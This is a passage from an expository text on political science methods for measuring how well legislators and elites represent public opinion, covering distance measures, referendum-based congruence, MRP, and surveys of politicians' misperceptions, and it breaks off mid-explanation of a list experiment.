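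Achen proposed replacing the correlation with three measures:

- Proximity is the average squared distance between a representative and each constituent. A smaller number means they are closer.
- Centrism is the squared distance between the representative and the constituents' average position. It is zero when the representative stands exactly at the average.
- Responsiveness is the slope of the regression line, as in the earlier examples.

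Proximity and centrism are connected by an exact formula:

mean squared distance = squared distance from the average + variance

If three constituents are at 2, 4 and 6 and their representative is at 5, the squared distances from the representative are 9, 1 and 1, with a mean of 3.67. The constituents' average is 4, so the representative's squared distance from that average is 1. The variance, which is the constituents' own mean squared distance from their average, is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. The mean squared distance from the representative is the sum of these two numbers, 1 + 2.67 = 3.67. This formula always holds because the constituents' deviations above and below their average cancel out.

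The representative can change only the 1, which is the squared distance between her position and her constituents' average. If she moved to 4, the mean squared distance would fall to 2.67, the lowest possible value. Constituents at 0, 4 and 8 also have an average of 4, but their variance is 10.67. Even a representative exactly at their average would have a much larger mean squared distance from them than the first representative had from her constituents. Proximity therefore shows how well constituents' wishes are met, but centrism is the fairer way to judge the representative, who did not choose how divided the district is.

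Group averages can mislead for the same reason. Suppose half of one group want 0 and half want 10, while everyone in another group wants 7. A policy of 5 matches the first group's average but is five points from what each of its members wants. It is only two points from what everyone in the second group wants. Bartels draws on Achen to make this point about comparisons of rich and poor citizens, where researchers often have only the average preference of each income group.

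Squaring the distances gives extra weight to people who are far from their representative, and it makes the average the best position for a representative to take. With unsquared distances, the best position would be the median, and the formula above would not hold.

Small samples inflate centrism, the opposite of their effect on a correlation, and make representation look worse by adding distance that isn't there. If the variance within a district is 4, the average of 13 random interviews has an error variance of 4/13, or .31. A representative who stood exactly at the true average would typically appear about half a point away. Proximity doesn't have this bias, because the mean squared distance to a random sample of constituents is correct on average at any sample size.

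Measuring distance requires both groups' positions on one scale, which researchers seldom have. Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2013), in *Representation*, say that later studies of Congress have generally followed Achen in reporting the slope, which doesn't require a common scale. His criticism of correlations thus changed what researchers calculate, but most still don't measure how far representatives are from their constituents.

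They also warn that a higher slope is not necessarily better. If the slope is too steep, members from the most liberal and most conservative districts will take positions more extreme than their constituents'. If members and constituents are measured on the same scale, a slope of 2 would mean that two districts one point apart had members two points apart.

### Laws that went to a referendum

Matsusaka avoided small samples and the problem of scales by using laws on which both legislators and the public had voted. Twenty-three American states let citizens petition for a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. He used 33 laws that went to a referendum this way in 10 states, including California's ban on plastic grocery bags and an Alaskan law that let hunters use aircraft to hunt wolves. For each of 4,192 votes by legislators, he used the referendum returns to find out whether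 most voters in the legislator's district supported the law.

Referendum returns count every ballot, so they have no sampling error, although they leave out people who didn't vote. They come months after the legislature acted, and a campaign may have changed some minds in between, so Matsusaka interprets the result as the opinion of voters who have heard the arguments. Few laws provoke a referendum, and those that do are probably more controversial than most, which limits what the sample can show about ordinary legislation.

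Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Matsusaka calculated the slope and the congruence separately for each chamber on each law, which gave him 66 pairs of figures. The slope explained almost none of the variation in congruence, with an R-squared of 0.006 (on a scale from 0, for no explanation, to 1), so responsiveness was a poor substitute for congruence in these votes.

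The North Dakota senate had the steepest slope, on a 2015 law, but only 35.6% of its votes matched district majorities. The California senate had the most negative slope, on a 1998 law, yet 75% of its votes matched. In 2003, every California senator in the sample voted with their district's majority on a law about employer health coverage, but the state's voters repealed it.

A steep slope and poor congruence can easily occur together. Suppose a law has 45% support in each of ten districts and 25% in each of five others. The ten members from the first group vote for it, and the other five vote against. The slope is steep, because each extra percentage point of support goes with an increase of five percentage points in the chance of a yes vote. But the law passes even though most voters in every district oppose it, and only five of the fifteen members vote the way most of their constituents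 would.

Some of the poor fit between the two measures may be noise. The upper chambers averaged only 38 votes per law, and a slope estimated from 38 yes-or-no votes is imprecise. That imprecision would weaken the slope's observed relation to congruence even if the true relation were strong. This is less of a problem for Matsusaka's comparisons of larger groups, where each slope is estimated from hundreds of votes.

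| Group of votes | Congruence | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that voters approved | 79.6% | 2.69 |
| Laws that voters repealed | 48.8% | 3.20 |
| States with term limits | 61.4% | 3.17 |
| States without term limits | 71.3% | 2.67 |
| Lower chambers | 66.3% | 2.93 |
| Upper chambers | 66.4% | 2.66 |
| Legislators from competitive districts | 60.4% | 2.80 |
| Legislators from other districts | 67.7% | 2.82 |

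Comparing approved and repealed laws is mainly a check that the measures work. Every law in the sample had passed the legislature, so if most districts then voted against it, many legislators must have voted differently from their districts. A working measure should therefore be lower for repealed laws. Congruence is 31 percentage points lower for them, but the slope is higher, so it fails the check.

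In states with term limits, legislators' votes matched majority opinion less often, but the slope was higher. (Matsusaka describes the slopes the other way round in his text; the figures here are from his table.) Votes also matched less often in competitive districts, those won by less than ten points in the last election, perhaps because it is harder to tell what the majority wants in an evenly divided district. The slope for these districts was almost the same as for the others. The match rate and the slope both differed little between the two chambers.

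Matsusaka's method of calculating these slopes helps explain the results. He let each chamber have its own general level of support for each law, then measured how individual legislators differed from that level. This is a sensible way to test whether legislators from more favourable districts are more likely to vote yes, but it removes any tendency of the chamber as a whole to support laws that its voters oppose, which congruence does measure.

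The slope was 1.06 among Democrats alone and 1.09 among Republicans alone, far below the figures in the table, which combine the parties. So a large part of the apparent responsiveness seems to arise because different districts elect different parties. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025), a companion article on the same votes, found that legislators' ideology was the main explanation of how they voted, with constituent opinion second. It found no reliable connection between congruence and competitive elections or term limits. A matching vote may therefore mean only that voters had picked someone who agreed with them, which is influence only if they chose the legislator partly for those views.

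Matsusaka wants researchers to revisit earlier findings that relied on responsiveness, such as Gilens and Page's 2014 finding that policy was more responsive to rich Americans than to poor ones. Three later studies found that the two groups got what they wanted about equally often, or even that the poor did so more often. Bartels argues that such results don't refute the original claim, because people can get what they want without having any influence. He also criticises one of the three studies for examining only 185 of 1,779 proposed policies, those on which affluent and middle-income majorities disagreed. This made its key estimates four or five times less precise, so its nearly even result was weak evidence either way. Bartels's argument is stronger if the question is who has power, but Matsusaka's measure is the relevant one for finding out whether the poor get the policies they prefer.

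### Responsiveness over time

Responsiveness is easier to justify when the question is whether policy keeps up with changing opinion, and Matsusaka accepts that it may be the right measure there. In his minimum-wage example, the unresponsive government ended up exactly where its citizens wanted, and the responsive one ended up $3 too high. But suppose citizens in both places go on wanting another dollar every year, and both governments carry on as before. After three more years, each is $3 from what its citizens want. In the fourth, the unresponsive government is $4 away and its gap is still growing, while the responsive one is still $3 away. Distance measures how closely policy matches what citizens want now, and the slope helps predict how closely it will match if they change their minds.

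A slope can also have meaningful units when distance can't be calculated. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, studied the defence budget in the first year of the Reagan administration. In a 1980 survey, constituents had rated their support for defence spending on a seven-point scale from greatly decreasing it to greatly increasing it, with an average of 19 answers per district. Bartels used three roll calls, together with characteristics of the members and their districts, to estimate how many billions of dollars each member wanted to spend. The study could not measure how close members were to their constituents, because the survey answers were not in dollars. It estimated that each extra point of support in a district was associated with an increase of $12.87 billion in the member's preferred budget.

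From this, Bartels estimated that public demand had added almost $17 billion to the budget, or about 10%. The estimate relies on the large assumption that a slope found by comparing districts in a single year also predicts what the whole House would have done if the country had felt differently. Bartels acknowledges that events such as the Iranian hostage crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may also have swayed members directly. The slope is also imprecise. Its standard error is 5.82, so values from about $1.5 billion to $24 billion per point are consistent with the data.

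Slopes calculated the same way over many years can show how representation has changed. Bartels and colleagues calculated them for the House from 1875 to 2010. Most of that period had no opinion surveys, so they used each district's presidential vote as a proxy for its preferences and a summary of each member's roll calls to measure behaviour. In the South, where one party dominated and states kept most Black citizens from voting, responsiveness was low and slowly fell through the early twentieth century. Elsewhere it fluctuated considerably. Because voters and members are measured on different scales, the trend shows how sharply members from different districts diverged, but not whether they moved closer to the people they represented.

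To track opinion over time, a researcher has to survey the same places repeatedly. Small samples are then an even bigger problem, because the measured change between two surveys contains the errors of both. If the variance within a district is 4 on the 0-to-10 scale, the change between two surveys of 13 people each has a standard error of .78. A district where nobody had changed their mind could easily appear to have moved by most of a point. With 200 people in each survey, the standard error falls to .2.

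## Putting leaders and the public on one scale

Thirteen interviews give a poor estimate of opinion in one congressional district, but 116 such samples add up to about 1,500 interviews, enough for a decent estimate of national opinion. Researchers who compare leaders as a group with the public as a group therefore avoid much of the sampling problem. But they can no longer link a decision-maker to the particular people she serves, and they need both groups' answers on the same scale.

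For *Participation in America* (1972), Sidney Verba and Norman Nie asked citizens and leaders in the same American communities which local problems most needed attention. They measured how much the two groups' priorities overlapped, which they called concurrence. Leaders agreed more with politically active citizens than with inactive ones. The active citizens may have persuaded the leaders, but active citizens also tended to be better off and better educated, as leaders were, and people in similar circumstances often worry about similar things.

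*Affluence and Congruence* (Lupu and Warner, 2022) compared what 24,000 citizens and 800 legislators in seventeen African countries named as the most important problems facing their country. Legislators' priorities were closer to those of affluent citizens on economic problems, but closer to those of the poorest on what Lupu and Warner class as cultural issues, such as discrimination. Questions about priorities need no numbered scale, but they don't record which policies people want, and two people who both name crime may want opposite ones.

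Swedish surveys ask about policy directly. In eight election cycles from 1985 to 2010, they asked citizens and members of parliament to rate policy proposals from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). The 1998 proposals included applying to join NATO, accepting fewer refugees and banning pornography. Swedes vote mainly for party lists, so the natural comparison is between a party's supporters and its members of parliament. *Representation from Above* (1996), by Peter Esaiasson and Sören Holmberg, compared voters with members and concluded that politicians lead opinion more than they follow it. If so, close agreement would be poor evidence of voters' influence.

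The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, has surveyed both the public and foreign-policy leaders since the 1970s. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) draws on seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 leaders and 13,687 members of the public. Some foreign-policy leaders, such as scholars at research institutes, are unelected and represent no district, so researchers can only compare leaders and the public as whole groups.

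### When members' errors cancel out

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Weissberg distinguished dyadic representation, between one member and one district, from collective representation, between the whole legislature and the whole public. Collective representation can be good even when dyadic representation is bad. The invented example below has three districts of equal size and uses the 0-to-10 spending scale.

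| District | Constituents | Member | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The members are on average 1.67 points from their districts. But the chamber's average position is 5.33 and the public's is 5, so the chamber is only a third of a point from the public. The chamber's gap can never exceed the members' average distance, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The two are equal when all the gaps are in the same direction. If the members were at 5, 7 and 9, for example, each would be two points above their district, and the chamber would be two points above the public.

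Differences between members' views and those of their districts can cancel out across a legislature, even if no member has paid attention to voters. Close agreement between a legislature and the public is therefore weaker evidence of influence than equally close agreement between members and their own districts.

*Preference Aggregation, Representation, and Elected American Political Institutions* (Bafumi and Herron, 2007) placed US voters, senators and House members on a single left-right scale, using voters' survey answers and members' roll-call votes. After the November 2006 elections, the median member of each chamber was close to the median American voter, which had not been true of the outgoing Congress. Yet senators tended to be more extreme than the median voter in their states, and Congress represented each state's typical partisan better than its typical voter. Bafumi and Herron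 suggested that these mismatches cancelled out across the country.

But the result for the House changed by the time the study was published. *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism* (2010) reported that the median member of the new House was too liberal for the median voter, just as the median member of the old House had been too conservative. So whether a chamber appears to match the country can depend on exactly where researchers place the two groups on the scale.

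### Comparing whole distributions

Averages and medians also don't show how widely opinion is spread. Matt Golder and Jacek Stramski (2010) therefore distinguished two comparisons. One-to-many congruence is how close a single position, such as a government's policy, is to the positions of many citizens. Many-to-many congruence is how closely the full range of opinion among legislators resembles that among citizens. The figures below are invented.

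| Position | Citizens | Legislators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% |

Citizens are on average 0.8 points from the government's policy if it adopts position 3, and 2 points away if it adopts position 5. These one-to-many calculations ignore where the other legislators stand.

In the many-to-many comparison, both groups have an average and a median of 3, so neither statistic shows the difference between them. The earth mover's distance does. It treats each distribution as heaps of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one set of heaps into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Matching the citizens' distribution to the legislators' requires moving 10% of citizens from position 2 to position 1, which takes 10 × 1 = 10 units of work, and another 10% from position 3 to position 1,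 which takes 10 × 2 = 20. The same moves on the other side, from 4 to 5 and from 3 to 5, take another 30. The total is 60, and dividing by 100% gives a distance of 0.6 scale points.

On a single scale, comparing running totals gives this number more quickly. Adding up the citizens' shares from left to right gives totals of 10, 30, 70, 90 and 100%. The legislators' totals are 30, 40, 60, 70 and 100%. The differences, ignoring sign, are 20, 10, 10, 20 and 0, which again sum to 60.

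Computer scientists, among them Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas, used the earth mover's distance to compare the colours and textures of images. Lupu, Selios and Warner (2017), in *A New Measure of Congruence*, applied it to the study of representation, partly because it can compare opinions on several issues at once. Suppose half of citizens are left-wing on both taxes and immigration and the other half are right-wing on both. Suppose also that half of legislators are left-wing on taxes and right-wing on immigration, and the other half are the reverse. Citizens and legislators match perfectly on each issue taken separately, but no legislator agrees with any citizen on both. When the earth mover's distance is calculated on the two issues together, it is above zero.

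It still can't detect the problem Weissberg described. Members could swap districts, leaving every voter with a representative they disagree with, and the distance would stay the same.

### Legislators in 52 countries

Lupu and Warner used the measure to ask whether legislators are closer to rich citizens than to poor ones. They gathered every publicly available survey of national legislators they could find and matched each one with public surveys from the same legislative term. This gave them 92,000 observations of legislators and 3.9 million of citizens, from 52 countries and 565 country-years (one country in one year). The United States is missing because, according to Lupu and Warner, no publicly available survey of members of Congress has been conducted since Miller and Stokes's, which had no left-right question.

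The surveys asked people to place themselves between left and right, usually on scales of 5 to 11 points. Lupu and Warner converted each scale so that it ran from −1 to 1:

new score = 2 × (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option) − 1

A 7 on a 0-to-10 scale becomes 0.4, and a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale becomes 0.5.

Lupu and Warner then divided citizens into five groups by affluence and compared each with the legislators. The richest fifth had an average earth mover's distance of 0.18. Less affluent citizens were about 0.03 further away, or 16%. Converted back to a 0-to-10 scale, 0.03 is 0.15 of a point, so the difference is consistent but not large. In the quarter of country-years when rich and poor disagreed most, the poorest fifth were 31% further away than the richest. They found no reliable difference between the richest fifth and the middle fifth.

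They also calculated the distance between every citizen and every legislator in the same country-year, and preferred this method because it kept more information about individuals. But it fits poorly with their own idea of good representation. They argue that a legislature made up entirely of people at the median position would be far from ideal, because minority views belong there too, yet that legislature has the lowest average distance between pairs. With the citizens in the table above, the average is 0.8 if every legislator is at 3 and 1.2 if the legislature mirrors the citizens exactly. The earth mover's distance reverses the ranking, with 0.8 for the first legislature and 0 for the second. Both methods gave a similar gap between rich and poor, so the choice matters little for that result, but it could matter a great deal when comparing legislatures.

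### Whether a 7 means the same to everyone

Bartels doubts that converting the scales made the answers comparable. Suppose every citizen and legislator in a country leans very slightly left. Citizens who answer on a 0-to-10 scale choose 4, which becomes −0.2. Legislators who answer on a 1-to-5 scale choose 3, the closest option, which becomes 0. People who agree now appear 0.2 apart, which is more than the average distance Lupu and Warner found for the rich. Lupu and Warner controlled for the scales each group used, which should remove the typical effect of such differences but may not remove the effect in a particular country.

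Even if the scales were identical, people might understand them differently. A legislator who spends her days among committed partisans may think of herself as a moderate and choose 5, while a voter with the same opinions chooses 7. Lupu and Warner acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If the legislators' scores are all 0.1 too high, any estimate of their distance from the public is wrong by up to 0.1. A comparison of rich and poor citizens is safer, because both groups are compared with the same legislators, but the error can still distort it. Suppose the poor stand at −0.2, the rich at 0.2 and the legislators at 0, so that the two groups are equally well represented. If the legislators are wrongly placed at 0.1, the rich appear to be 0.1 away and the poor 0.3. But errors like this could produce a gap across 565 country-years only if they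 made the rich look closer to legislators in most of them.

Confused answers are a more serious worry, because they could produce such a pattern. Lupu and Warner note that people with less formal education often find the left-right scale harder to use. If poorer respondents pick numbers more haphazardly, their answers will be more spread out and therefore further from those of legislators, whatever they want. When Lupu and Warner looked only at respondents who knew a lot about politics, the results were similar.

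They also compared Latin American citizens' and legislators' answers to questions on specific policies, which were worded almost identically for both groups. The richest fifth of citizens were about 7% closer to legislators than the poorest fifth on economic policy, but the poorest were 37% closer on same-sex marriage. In Sweden, too, workers were further from legislators than white-collar professionals were on economic proposals, but closer on cultural ones. Haphazard answers can't easily explain why the poor are closer on some issues. There is therefore fairly good evidence that legislators side with the affluent on economic policy, although the size of the gap remains uncertain.

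Differences in wording can matter as much as differences in scales. Bartels notes that Americans support help for poor people far less when a survey calls it "welfare", and that more of them say they would "not allow" a communist's speech than say they would "forbid" it. If legislators get one wording and voters the other, a survey could find disagreement where none exists. Achen's distance measures depend on a common scale, but he had to assume one when he reanalysed the 1958 interviews. Members of Congress had been asked about more specific programmes than their constituents had, and he converted both sets of answers to the same range and treated them as comparable.

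### Three ways to make answers comparable

The simplest remedy is to give both groups the same concrete proposal. Bafumi and Herron asked voters survey questions modelled on bills that Congress had voted on. Bartels and colleagues call the assumption that such answers are comparable to members' votes "unusually plausible, even if it is not airtight". A survey respondent considers a sentence or two, while a member votes on a complete bill and may be under pressure from party leaders. A member may also vote no because a bill does too little, and that vote looks the same as a no from a colleague who thinks it does too much.

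The referendums that Matsusaka studied avoid the problem of survey wording, but few laws lead to a referendum. Answers to more concrete questions are generally weaker evidence about anything else the legislature does.

Joint scaling combines many concrete answers into a single position for each person. It uses item response models, which psychologists developed to estimate ability from answers to test questions. A common version gives the chance that a person supports a conservative bill as:

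chance of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

Here x is the person's position, with higher numbers further right, and c is the bill's cut-off, the position at which someone is equally likely to say yes or no. The number b measures how sharply the bill divides left from right, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If b is 1 and c is 0, a senator with a 73% chance of saying yes is at 1, and a voter with a 27% chance is at −1. In practice, a computer estimates all the positions and cut-offs together from many votes and answers.

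Positions estimated this way are only relative. Adding 5 to every senator's position and to the cut-off of every bill leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Positions estimated from senators' votes therefore can't be compared with positions estimated from voters' answers to different questions. Shared questions solve this by giving both groups the same cut-offs, but only if both understand the questions the same way. If voters mistake the bill above for a milder one with a cut-off of −1, the voter with a 27% chance of saying yes is actually at −2, and the distance from the senator is 3, not the estimated 2. If voters make similar mistakes about most of the shared questions, adding more questions won't help.

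Joint scaling can also make voters look more moderate than they are. Someone who wants much higher taxes and a complete halt to immigration gives one left-wing answer and one right-wing answer, so the model may place him in the middle. Members of Congress vote with their parties more consistently, so it places them nearer the ends of the scale. Legislators may therefore look more extreme than voters partly because their positions are more consistent.

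Anchoring questions approach the problem from the other direction, by measuring how each person uses the scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions of two imaginary politicians, one on the left and one on the right, and places both of them as well as themselves. The researcher then calculates where each person stands between the two:

adjusted position = (self − left politician) / (right politician − left politician)

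Suppose a voter and a legislator both place themselves at 7. The voter puts the two politicians at 3 and 7, so his adjusted position is (7 − 3)/(7 − 3) = 1, level with the politician on the right. The legislator puts them at 1 and 9, so her adjusted position is (7 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, which is to the left of the voter's even though they gave the same answer.

This works only if legislators and the public imagine the same politicians when they read the descriptions, and if people judge themselves by the standard they apply to others. A legislator may picture a faction she knows well, and many people consider their own views more reasonable than anyone else's. The questions also take up interview time, which legislators rarely have to spare. Lupu and Warner could not use this method because the surveys they had collected had no anchoring questions.

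### Whether leaders differ because of who they are

Even on a perfect common scale, leaders and the public would answer differently, partly because leaders are more educated than average, older, and more often men. If graduates tend to favour free trade, a group with more graduates will favour it more, whether or not its members are leaders.

Reweighting can separate the two explanations. Suppose 30% of the public are graduates, and 80% of those graduates support a trade deal, compared with 50% of everyone else. Public support is then 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59%. Among leaders, 90% are graduates, and 82% of the graduates and 52% of the rest support the deal, so overall support is 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 52 = 79%. The raw gap is 20 percentage points. If the public had the same share of graduates as the leaders, its support would be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%. Education therefore accounts for 18 points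 of the gap, leaving 2. To adjust for several characteristics at once, researchers normally use a regression that includes education, sex, age and an indicator for being a leader. The coefficient on that indicator is the remaining gap.

Joshua Kertzer applied this reasoning to foreign policy in a 2022 article, *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*. Using twelve rounds of surveys of leaders and the public over 43 years, he found that many of the differences in attitudes came from the makeup of the two groups rather than leaders' expertise. He also combined results from 162 experimental treatments tested on both leaders and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions.

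In a replication, Guntermann and Lenz found a strong correlation between the attitudes of leaders and the public on foreign policy, which they took as confirmation of Kertzer's analysis. But this correlation, like those from 1958, shows only that the two groups tend to like and dislike the same policies, not how far apart the two groups are.

The adjustment is useful for finding out why leaders and the public disagree, for example whether expertise or access to secret information changes people's minds. It is less useful for judging whether leaders represent the public. In the trade example, 79% of leaders and 59% of the public support the deal, while the non-graduates who make up most of the public are evenly split. The leaders' enthusiasm is typical of graduates, but that does not make non-graduates any better represented. The same choice about whether to adjust arises when comparing AI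 experts with the public, since experts are also an unusual group. There may also be too few leaders without degrees for a reliable adjustment. A survey of 300 leaders with the mix in this example would include only 30, so the estimate of their support would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

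## What officials believe the public wants, and tests of influence

An official who wants to follow the public can still fail because she misjudges what it wants. A researcher who compares only polls and officials' votes can't tell this mistake from indifference. Miller and Stokes asked members of Congress what their districts wanted, and a few small studies did the same in the 1960s and 1970s, but researchers then mostly dropped the question. They returned to it once they could e-mail thousands of politicians and check the politicians' guesses against very large public surveys.

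For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron surveyed candidates for American state legislatures in 2012 and 2014. About 1,800 answered in 2014, including 685 who already held office. Each guessed what percentage of people in the district would agree with each of several policy statements. The statements came almost word for word from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, in which 56,200 Americans gave their own opinions that year. In the last two columns, a minus sign means that the candidates guessed too low.

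| Policy | Average district support | Average guess | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | −6 | −15 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −6 | −13 |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |
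| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | −3 | +13 |

On average, politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were on all seven policies. Many shared Heitkamp's doubt that support for background checks was as high as polls showed. Winning elections made little difference, since sitting legislators underestimated that support by 32 percentage points. Candidates had erred in the same direction in the 2012 survey. About 9% of people in the average district wanted to abolish all federal welfare programmes, but candidates guessed 32%. That comparison is less exact, because the public had answered the welfare question two years earlier.

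Some of these errors may come from caution. People who are unsure of a percentage often guess near 50%, which would make an 84% majority look smaller and a 9% minority look bigger. But caution can't move an average guess past 50%, as happened with assault rifles and abortion, or from 46% to 37%.

The gap on background checks also depends on whether "support" means support for the idea or for a particular bill. In Gallup's 2013 polls, the Senate's measure was less popular than the idea. A politician thinking of an actual bill might reasonably guess lower than the survey figure, though 48% would still be too low.

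Politicians knew roughly where their districts stood relative to others. Their guesses rose steadily with actual support, but at every level of support they were too low for liberal policies and too high for conservative ones. A study that reported only the correlation between perceptions and opinion, as Miller and Stokes did in 1958, would have missed this error.

### Estimating opinion in each district

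Broockman and Skovron calculated the average error by subtracting each survey respondent's answer (1 for support, 0 for opposition) from the guess of that district's politician, then averaging the results so that every politician counted equally. If a politician guesses 80% support and six of ten respondents support the policy, the gap is −0.2 for those six and 0.8 for the other four, which averages 0.2. Ten people are too few to measure a district well, but the average across districts can still be accurate because chance errors in different districts tend to cancel out. These errors shrink a correlation towards zero, but they don't do the same to the average.

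To compare each politician with his own district, Broockman and Skovron used multilevel regression and poststratification, usually shortened to MRP. It has two steps.

In the first step, a researcher fits a regression to the whole national survey, predicting people's answers from characteristics such as age, race, education and gender, and from where they live. The model is "multilevel" because it gives each place its own adjustment but pulls that adjustment towards what is typical of similar places. The pull is stronger where there are fewer respondents. In the simplest version, which ignores personal characteristics, the estimate is:

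district estimate = reliability × district sample average + (1 − reliability) × national average

Reliability here is defined as in the 1958 study. With 13 respondents in a district and 5% of the variance between districts, it is .41. If 70% of those respondents support a policy that 50% of the country supports, the district's estimated support is .41 × 70 + .59 × 50, or about 58%.

In the second step, poststratification, the researcher weights the model's prediction for each group by that group's share of the population in the census. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates in a district support a policy, and the census shows that 20% of residents are graduates. The estimate is .2 × 70 + .8 × 50, or 54%. If 60% of the survey's respondents in the district were graduates, the unweighted average would be 62%. Broockman and Skovron used much finer groups, defined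 by age, race, education, gender and district.

MRP improves on Erikson's simulations because two districts with the same census profile can receive different estimates. But it also makes districts look more alike than they are, which can distort measures of how well officials tell districts apart. Officials' average error is less affected, because MRP raises the estimates for some districts and lowers them for others. Broockman and Skovron found that officials' errors were similar in size with and without MRP.

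### Senior staff in Congress

Members of Congress rely on aides to tell them what constituents think. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) e-mailed a survey in August 2016 to the chief of staff and legislative director in every congressional office, and 101 people from 91 offices completed it. They asked these aides to guess constituents' support for five policies and compared the guesses with MRP estimates for the member's district or state.

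Of these staffers, 91% underestimated support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Nearly all Republican staffers, and to a lesser extent Democratic ones, also underestimated support for raising the minimum wage and for infrastructure spending. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act (President Obama's health-care law), while nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it.

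MRP's own errors are too small to explain these results. Earlier researchers had checked the method behind the climate estimates against independent local polls and found it accurate to within about seven points. 72% of staffers missed by more than that.

Staffers with more years in Congress were no more accurate, and close elections made little difference. On background checks, the estimates of Republican staffers who expected their boss to win by only two points were still off by about 43 points.

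Within each party, staffers' guesses were mostly unrelated to differences in opinion between constituencies. Only two of the ten combinations of party and issue showed a statistically significant link. This is weak evidence that staffers can't tell constituencies apart, because the survey had only about 50 staffers from each party and MRP shrinks the estimated differences between constituencies. Broockman and Skovron had far more respondents and found a strong relationship.

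### Projection and a conservative lean

The guesses in these surveys seem to contain two kinds of error. One is projection, in which people assume that others share their opinions. Staffers who supported a policy guessed higher public support for it than staffers who opposed it, and the gap ranged from 17 points (for infrastructure) to 36 points. The other is that both parties misjudge the public in the same direction.

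The errors in the earlier table can be roughly separated into lean and projection. If projection pushes Democrats and Republicans equally far in opposite directions, the lean is the average of their errors and projection is half the difference between them. This gives a lean of about 8 points and projection of about 6 for same-sex marriage, and a lean of 37 points and projection of 5 for background checks. The calculation is crude because the two parties' candidates ran in partly different districts. But when Broockman and Skovron looked only at districts where both candidates had answered, Democrats and Republicans still disagreed about the same constituents.

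Across the whole legislature, errors from projection can cancel out if the parties are evenly matched, much as Weissberg argued that members' departures from their districts can, but errors that run in the same direction in both parties do not cancel out.

Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians overestimate how conservative the public is because of whom they hear from. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. In earlier decades, when the parties' supporters made contact at similar rates, politicians did not appear to have the same bias.

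Congressional offices rely on the people who contact them for information about constituents' views. For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), researchers interviewed eighteen senior staffers and found that offices log calls, letters and e-mails in databases but rarely use polls to learn what constituents think about policy. On issues that attract little mail, staffers ask organised groups for their views. One chief of staff described sorting messages about health-care repeal into three piles: people who wanted to keep the existing law, people who thought repeal did not go far enough, and people who supported the bill. Such a tally can badly misrepresent the views of constituents who did not write, even if it is accurate for those who did.

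But contact from American conservatives can't explain why politicians in other countries make the same error. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the guesses of 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland with surveys of the public in each country. Most of the politicians overestimated how conservative the public was, and unequal contact did not account for it. They made the same mistake about their own party's voters, according to The Conversation's *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative than they really are*. Across more than 10,000 guesses, the politicians were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens.

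Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, encouraged officials in Sweden and Switzerland not to project their own views onto the public. The officials then overestimated support for their favoured policies by less, but they were no better at identifying which side had the majority.

The newest evidence suggests that surveys have exaggerated how badly politicians misjudge their constituents. Between 2020 and 2023, 1,865 Canadian local politicians placed their average constituent on a left-right scale, typically more than half a point too far right compared with an MRP estimate based on 94,000 citizens' descriptions of themselves. In 2024, researchers also asked 788 politicians to distribute twenty tokens along the scale, each standing for 5% of residents. The average error was 0.67 points when politicians gave a single number and 0.19 when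 they placed tokens. Politicians who placed the tokens first also gave better single numbers afterwards, which suggests that some errors come from answering quickly.

A less flattering explanation is that anyone who spreads twenty tokens across a scale will tend to produce an average near its middle, and Canadian towns probably are near the middle. Politicians may then have based their later single-number estimate on the distribution they had just made. Asking them to estimate the percentage of people who support a policy, when the true figure is 80 or 90%, would help test this explanation. The left-right scale also raises the earlier problem that a 6 may mean different things to a politician and a voter.

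Projection is the better established of the two errors. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, an interview about a later study, a researcher describes a large and persistent tendency among elites to believe that the public agrees with them. The interviewer points out that the study gave less support for the other error, a general conservative lean in how elites perceive the public.

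### A question staffers would rather not answer

Some influences on officials are embarrassing to admit. If a researcher asked staffers directly whether campaign contributors had changed their thinking, many who had been swayed would deny it, even in a confidential survey, because saying yes would mean admitting to something close to selling access. Hardly anyone would falsely claim to have been swayed, so the survey would undercount those who were.

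Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing themselves. It worked as follows:

1. They divided the staffers at random into two groups.
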